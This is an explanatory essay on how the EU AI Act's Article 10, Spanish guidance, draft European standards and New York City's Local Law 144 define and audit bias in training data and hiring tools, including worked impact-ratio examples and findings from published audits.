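The EU's AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train these systems, adjust their settings (validation) and test them. A guide from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), reproduces the article as first adopted. Given the system's intended purpose, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people the system will assess.

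The company (the "provider" in the Act) that develops a system must also consider where its data came from and state its assumptions about what they measure. It must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate steps against any it finds.

These requirements settle some of the earlier disagreements by making the quality of a dataset depend on its use and tying the reference population to the people the system will assess. Article 10 also requires data to reflect the geographical setting where the system will be used, to the extent its purpose demands. A French employer who trained a hiring tool on Adult couldn't defend the choice of data by showing that it matched American earners in 1994.

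But the article has no formula or threshold for "sufficiently representative". The phrase could mean that each group's share of the data is close to its share of the applicants, or that each group has enough records for a reliable test. Those aims conflict when a group is small. If half the applicants were women, the article wouldn't show whether a table that was one-third women was sufficiently representative.

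It also leaves open whether unequal base rates are a bias when every label is correct. The reference to prohibited discrimination helps only partly, because discrimination law concerns how people are treated, while a provider has to judge in advance whether its data are likely to lead to unlawful treatment. The experiments on dataset measures give little reason to think counting records would be enough to make that judgment.

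### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A provider can't compare racial groups without knowing people's race, but EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions but not sex. A European company with records like those in the Adult dataset could compare men with women fairly easily, but would need a special legal basis to compare people by race.

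Article 10 of the EU's AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the EU moved this permission to a new Article 4a through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). A provider may use sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary for that purpose, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must secure the data, restrict their reuse, keep them from other parties and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.

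The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also extended this permission and delayed Article 10:

| Rule | Before the Omnibus | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use sensitive data to check high-risk systems for bias | Providers | Providers, and deployers (organisations that use the systems) |
| Who may use them to check other AI systems and models | Nobody, under the AI Act | Providers and deployers |
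| When Article 10 applies to high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| When Article 10 applies to high-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had wanted to relax the test from strict to ordinary necessity. Legislators restored the stricter version, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping strict necessity, the National Law Review reported.

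Article 4a states that extending the permission to more organisations creates no obligation for them to look for bias, so a company whose system isn't high-risk can still choose not to check. The safeguards may also make good testing harder. An outside auditor might count as another party who must not see the data, and a company that deletes people's records after correcting a bias would need new ones to check for bias among next year's applicants.

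As of December 2026, companies can therefore use the permission, but Article 10 doesn't yet bind anyone. Even after the new dates, it won't cover systems that were already on the market unless their designs change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the tool's data ever having to meet Article 10. The EU delayed the dates partly because the technical standards that providers need were late.

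### Spain's advice to providers

Until those standards arrive, providers have to rely on guidance such as AESIA's. The guide dates from December 2025, isn't legally binding and is due for an update to reflect the Omnibus. It turns Article 10 into a series of steps. A provider works out what information its system needs, then collects and prepares the data. Preparation includes measuring data quality, choosing features, labelling records and analysing the data for bias. Annexes list common sources of bias and ways to assess and treat it.

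One of the guide's running examples is a system for deciding which employees to promote. The provider would have to decide at the first step whether it needs records of past promotions or better evidence of who deserved promotion. AESIA warns that its examples are not general solutions, even for other models of the same type, and that each organisation must establish measures suited to its own system and purpose. Two providers could follow the guide carefully, choose different measures and disagree about whether the same staff records were biased.

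The guide's summary of Article 10 leaves out two of the law's qualifiers. "They will be error-free" lacks "to the best extent possible", and "representative" lacks "sufficiently". A provider who read only the summary would think the law required perfect data. Nobody could show that Adult meets that standard, because its income labels can no longer be checked against tax records.

### A European standard for "unwanted" bias

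The EU expects more precise definitions to come from harmonised standards, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. The Commission explained the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman. If the Commission approves a finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that companies following the standard comply with the parts of the law it covers. Using ETSI's metrics for Adult does not give a company this "presumption of conformity".

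Two of the drafts concern data. prEN 18284, on dataset quality, defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). It could eventually supply the numbers that Article 10 lacks. prEN 18283 covers how to assess and treat bias, whether from data or from a model's design. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the entry for prEN 18283 from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft dated November 2026. As a draft, it doesn't yet give anyone a presumption of conformity.

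DIN's summary of the scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording seems to let companies decide what counts as bias. Suppose a company specifies a tool that predicts the salary each applicant could get elsewhere. If women earn less in that market, an accurate tool will predict lower salaries for them. The company could say the tool is working as specified, so the gap isn't unwanted. The standard would then help the company check its tool against the company's own definition of bias, which an applicant might reject.

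The wording is sensible because a standard needs some way to distinguish a fault from a justified difference. A tool that estimates breast cancer risk, for example, should give women higher scores than men. The system's specification is an obvious place to look for that distinction. The term "unwanted bias" is also older than this draft. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the limits of European standards bodies, lists a 2024 technical specification on treating unwanted bias that was based on an international specification.

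The company's choice also has limits. The scope "includes" unwanted bias, so it can cover other kinds, and it applies this definition in the context of the AI Act. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, even if the providers don't consider them unwanted. The Commission could refuse to approve a standard that let companies exclude those biases by definition. When a gap is lawful but disputed, however, the company's specification may well determine whether anyone treats it as a bias.

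### Who writes the standards

The Commission describes standardisation as private, market-driven and based on consensus. It checks whether a standard meets the law's requirements, but has no power to interfere in the technical content beyond that. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee responsible for the AI standards, where they advise on the law but don't vote or help draft. This arrangement makes sense for technical questions such as the strength of a bolt, but is harder to justify for deciding which gaps between men and women count as bias, since that also depends on values.

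Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). This finding concerns the Commission's conduct and doesn't establish that the committee represents the people whom biased systems would affect.

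The committee writing Europe's test for representative data has tried to find out who takes part in its work. In 2025 it surveyed its 195 eligible participants and received 146 responses but, as ETUC noted, it couldn't fully guarantee that the results were representative.

Pressure to finish quickly may also reduce outsiders' influence. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if a draft gets enough support in its public enquiry, they will skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. A draft can still fail at the enquiry, as the one on quality management did in January 2026, when it won too few votes and attracted 1,288 comments. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government website, now lists that standard as published and prEN 18283 as still under development.

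### New York City's single formula

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, leaves much less to a company's judgement. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year and must publish a summary of the results. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

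This is the disparate impact ratio, always with the most successful group as the reference. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex.

*Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the law's term "bias audit" because the audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender. An audit could report an impact ratio of 1 for every race and gender group even if the tool rejected every applicant over 50.

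The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without violating this law. New York therefore specifies what employers must calculate without defining what result would be fair.

The calculation can also miss unequal outcomes when a tool scores people instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the audit would still report 1.

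For some tools, the formula makes the group that is treated better look disadvantaged. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports audits of plagiarism-detection software, where being "selected" is bad for the applicant. If the software flags 10% of one group and 20% of another, the first group gets an impact ratio of 0.5 and appears disadvantaged, although it was flagged half as often.

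### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the audits, because the city keeps no public collection of them. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The other 98% did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether it applies to their tools.

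Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Even a simple formula can leave room for interpretation. Under the law's definition, no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, mostly because auditors had chosen the comparison group differently.

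The law lets auditors use "test data" if an employer has too few real records. Of the 44 reports, 16% relied on test data, 75% used records from real applicants, and the source was unclear in the rest. Some auditors used a random-number function to create scores for imaginary applicants. Random scores tend to be about equal across groups, whatever the real tool does, so these audits could reveal almost nothing about the tool.

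When auditors use real records, they may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. This can hide disparities at a particular employer, just as pooling across jobs hid disparities in the pymetrics data. An employer can also rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Four employers appeared to have published some results from the same analyses.

### How missing data could change the result

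The most common problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law requires auditors to leave those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far they could change a group's selection rate:

lowest possible rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest possible rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

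A group's selection rate is lowest if everyone whose group is unknown belongs to it and was rejected, and highest if they all belong to it and were selected. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 30 applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. If all 30 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 out of 130, or 34.6%, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If all 30 were women whom the tool selected, the ratio would be 1.15.

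By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, 15 of the 30 would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.78, just under the threshold.

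These figures show that many of the published ratios are too uncertain to support a claim that a tool passed, not that 28% or 70% of the results were below 0.8. Auditors could narrow the range without much extra work, because they usually know whether the tool selected the people whose group is missing. If it had selected 15 of the 30 in the example, and all 30 were women, the women's rate would be 60 out of 130, or 46.2%, and the ratio would be 0.92 instead of 0.69.

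### Is a poor rule better than none?

The case for a fixed rule is that outsiders can hold companies to it. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits only because the law had made employers publish the same kind of number. Their ten recommendations would strengthen such laws, for example by creating a public collection of audits, covering more groups and requiring auditors to show the uncertainty from missing data. A fixed formula also takes little work to apply. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes software that automates compliance with the New York law, although its developers reported problems with the data requirements and the impact ratio.

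Common metrics could bring Europe a similar benefit. At present, a hospital that asks three sellers whether their records are representative may get answers it can't compare. If prEN 18284 becomes a harmonised standard, the hospital could ask all three for the same figures. The EU also hopes that standards will stop its member states from interpreting the law differently.

The case against settling the definition by rule is partly that companies learn to satisfy the rule without being fair. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose data or models that give better-looking results. An employer can also argue that the law doesn't apply. In its *Independent bias audit* (2026), PwC includes ratios for a hiring tool but reserves the right to argue that the tool isn't covered. PwC hadn't started using the tool, so the ratios came from the firm's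 historical data. Testing a tool before using it is good practice, but the results may not hold for later applicants.

Weak enforcement makes avoidance easier. *Local Law 144 statistics*, a page by the vendor AI Audits USA, reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while New York State's Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law, reports that the city failed to log most of the Comptroller's test calls as complaints about hiring tools. Better enforcement could fix this without changing the formula.

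A law or technical standard couldn't make one formula suitable for every use. Equal selection rates are a reasonable starting point for hiring, where a large gap at least needs an explanation. In the extra-care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients were sicker on average. An impact ratio of 1, meaning equal selection rates for Black and white patients, would have been a sign of unfairness because the programme would have denied help to some of the people who needed it most.

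A parliament setting a voting age only has to choose a number, because everyone agrees on how to measure age. To define fairness, it also has to choose what to measure, and the best choice for one use can be wrong for another. Rules for particular uses therefore seem more promising than a single definition for all datasets. A city could require one set of measures for hiring and another for health care, and change either if it turned out to reward the wrong behaviour. People who objected to a measure would at least know which elected officials were responsible for it. Responsibility is harder to trace when the choice is recorded in a company's specification or a committee's unpublished minutes.
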